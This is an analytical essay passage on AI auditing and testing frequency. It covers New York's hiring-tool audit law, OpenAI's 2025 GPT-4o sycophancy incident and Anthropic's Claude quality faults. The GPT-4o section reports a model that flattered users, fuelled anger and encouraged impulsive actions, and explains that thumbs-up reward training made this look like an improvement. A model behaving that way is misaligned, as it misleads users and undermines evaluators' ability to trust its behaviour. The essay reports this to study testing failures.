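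An impact ratio based on the median score can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, and that tenth consists of 140 men and 60 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43. The auditor could publish only the first figure and still comply with the law.

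In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, verified what the students found and counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice to applicants. Only 11 had both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. But the researchers had deliberately included employers already known to have posted audits, so 18 in 391 may overstate the share of employers that post them.

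### Why so few employers published an audit

Perhaps so few of the 391 employers published audit reports because the law didn't cover most of them. If one in ten used a tool within its scope, 39 should have published, and nearly half of those did. If half used one, only 9% of the covered employers published. The actual share is unknown. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York because of the law, an effect that counting audit reports would miss.

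The second explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers with identical software can therefore reach opposite answers, depending on how each describes its hiring process. As a result, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance".

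Some employers seem to have broken the law. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Employers may have a financial reason to do this, since publishing a low impact ratio could help applicants sue, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation.

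The third explanation is weak enforcement. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

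The department received only two complaints about such tools in the whole period, as Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But two complaints are poor evidence of compliance, because an applicant usually can't tell that software rejected them, and a caller who does suspect it may not get through. The hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.)

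The 17 potential problems can't explain why most employers published nothing, since all 32 companies had published something. Weak enforcement probably also contributed, because it lowers the risk of not publishing, but the employers' discretion makes it impossible to say by how much. The city could distinguish between the three explanations by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short yearly statement listing its hiring software and the reason any of it falls outside the law. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the reasons.

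Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had identified.

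The department's position changed in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and it treats algorithmic decisions as a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine has also stressed enforcing existing laws, as reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In May, a council member introduced a bill for a city office that would take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. More inspectors could make a large difference to this law, but having them does not yet show that employers test more or discriminate less.

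### What the published audits were worth

A second study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), looked at what employers did publish. The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool used for one kind of job.

The yearly repetition worked badly. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool, and the researchers may have missed some reports. Some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's, so they couldn't show any change since then. Reports often lacked a version number, so readers couldn't tell whether a different ratio came from new software or new applicants. Some employers or auditors also posted the new report at the old web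 address, which erased the earlier figures needed for comparison.

In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The second figure is higher partly because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and is counted if any one of them is below 0.8. Still, auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. The earliest reports may therefore have come mainly from employers with good results.

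Missing data also makes the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the figure dropped to 28% when they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones. A few audits had hardly any connection to real hiring, including some in which the auditor generated applicants' scores at random.

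Critics worry that such audits give tools undeserved credibility, which they call "audit washing", and there is some basis for this. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening.

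The best defence of these audits is that vendors could make the same claims without them, and nobody could check. Gerchick and colleagues could show how weak the evidence was only because the audit reports contained numbers. That is a reason to publish more, including the version tested, the source and dates of the data, and how many people the auditor left out. Auditors who report a pass should also have to state the pass mark.

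Another objection is that testing is a greater burden for small firms, which spread the work over fewer decisions. On the guesses made earlier, the lender with 120,000 applications a year spends 75 days on testing and the one with 3,600 spends 25, including the outside statistician, so the small lender does about 11 times as much testing per application. Local Law 144 partly deals with this by letting employers that use the same tool pool their data for an audit. Pooling takes little work, but Gerchick and colleagues found it often impossible to tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it. One employer might interview everyone above the median score and another only the top few, with very different effects. A small firm does better to use a shared audit for the tool itself and also count whom it actually interviewed, which needs only a spreadsheet.

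Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it, or made it harder to monitor.

### An over-agreeable ChatGPT

AI developers test far more often than New York's employers and have much better access to the model. Two well-documented failures from 2025 show what such tests can still miss.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI missed this problem before the release.

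Before release, OpenAI tested the update's mathematics, programming, chat performance and personality, and checked for dangerous answers, mostly ones that a malicious user might seek. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results were generally good, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update.

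The trial with users was also less independent of the training than it looked. Part of the update was to reward the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI judged the model in the trial partly by the same kind of feedback. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, the training makes the model more agreeable, and this then shows up in the trial as an improvement rather than a fault.

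By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even when other figures looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to announce even small changes.

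The episode illustrates another objection to testing, which is that a pass may make people less vigilant. Without the reassuring figures, OpenAI might have taken its experts' doubts more seriously. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and releasing updates based on impressions alone would be worse. A better remedy is to decide before testing what should happen if a tester feels uneasy but can't explain why. For example, the lender could let any experienced reviewer delay a release by two days so that colleagues have time to design a test for the concern.

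### Degraded answers from Claude

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, all three lay in the software and settings that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed requests made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
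- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into program code.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a hidden fault in a compiler (a program that translates code for the hardware). Claude sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its normal checks included benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers, and initial releases to a small group. The benchmarks missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules slowed the search for the cause by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

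The first fault was hard to detect with an ordinary test. As a rough calculation, suppose Claude normally answered 90% of test questions correctly, but only 45% when a request went to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average score would fall by 0.36 points. By the formula given earlier, a tester would need about 110,000 fresh questions per run to detect that drop reliably. Individual users could notice the fault easily, however, because once the system had sent someone to the wrong server, it tended to send their next messages there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

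Anthropic corrected the faults during September. It added a check for unexpected characters, developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The last change matters most for a fault like the first one, because a model tested on a correctly configured server will pass even if many customers are sent to the wrong one.

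In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. In one of them, on 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long the model reasons by default to make it faster, accepting a slight loss of intelligence that its tests had shown. Users disagreed with this trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

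The tests missed the other two. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but one test in a broader set, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop.

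Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers. The 2026 faults show that a developer can fix one gap in its tests and soon discover another. They don't show that the 2025 improvements failed, because those concerned the servers, while the 2026 faults arose in the product built on top of them.

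### How often would have been often enough?

Each of these faults lasted days or weeks, so a customer who tested the supplier's model once a quarter would probably have missed most of them. The last column gives the chance that a one-day test every 91 days would have coincided with the fault.

| Fault | Began | Corrected | Days | Chance for a quarterly test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-agreeable ChatGPT | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 | 5% |
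| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (first fix) | 30 | 33% |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | 9% |
| Compiler fault (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 | 11% |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | 16% |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | 4% |

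A daily check would have run while each of the six faults was present, but it might not have detected them. The developers' own tests missed them, even though those tests had more questions and better access than most customers could manage. User complaints helped expose each one, so a lender that relies on such a model should have someone read customers' and employees' reports of odd answers every day.

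These cases are also a biased sample. Companies rarely report faults that testing caught before release, and they can't report those nobody has noticed. The six faults therefore can't show what share of problems testing prevents.

To find out whether testing more often reduces harm, researchers would have to compare similar organisations that test at different frequencies. None of the studies described here did so. The face-analysis retest compared companies that had been audited with companies that had not, and the New York studies counted and examined audits without a comparison group of employers. Newer proposals for continuous testing don't yet provide this evidence either. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a way for UK public bodies to monitor AI systems throughout their use, but leaves its evaluation to later research. There is therefore very little controlled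 evidence that more frequent testing reduces harm, or by how much. The case for quarterly over yearly tests rests mainly on calculations of how long a fault would last.

A direct experiment seems feasible. A regulator could randomly assign 100 lenders to monthly or quarterly testing. If each lender had a serious fault once every two years, about 25 faults would occur in each group within a year, enough to see whether they lasted closer to 15 days on average or 45. The regulator would need a measure of harm that doesn't rely on the faults lenders report, because lenders that test more often would find more faults and so look worse. For example, independent reviewers could check a random sample of loan decisions from every lender at the end of the year.
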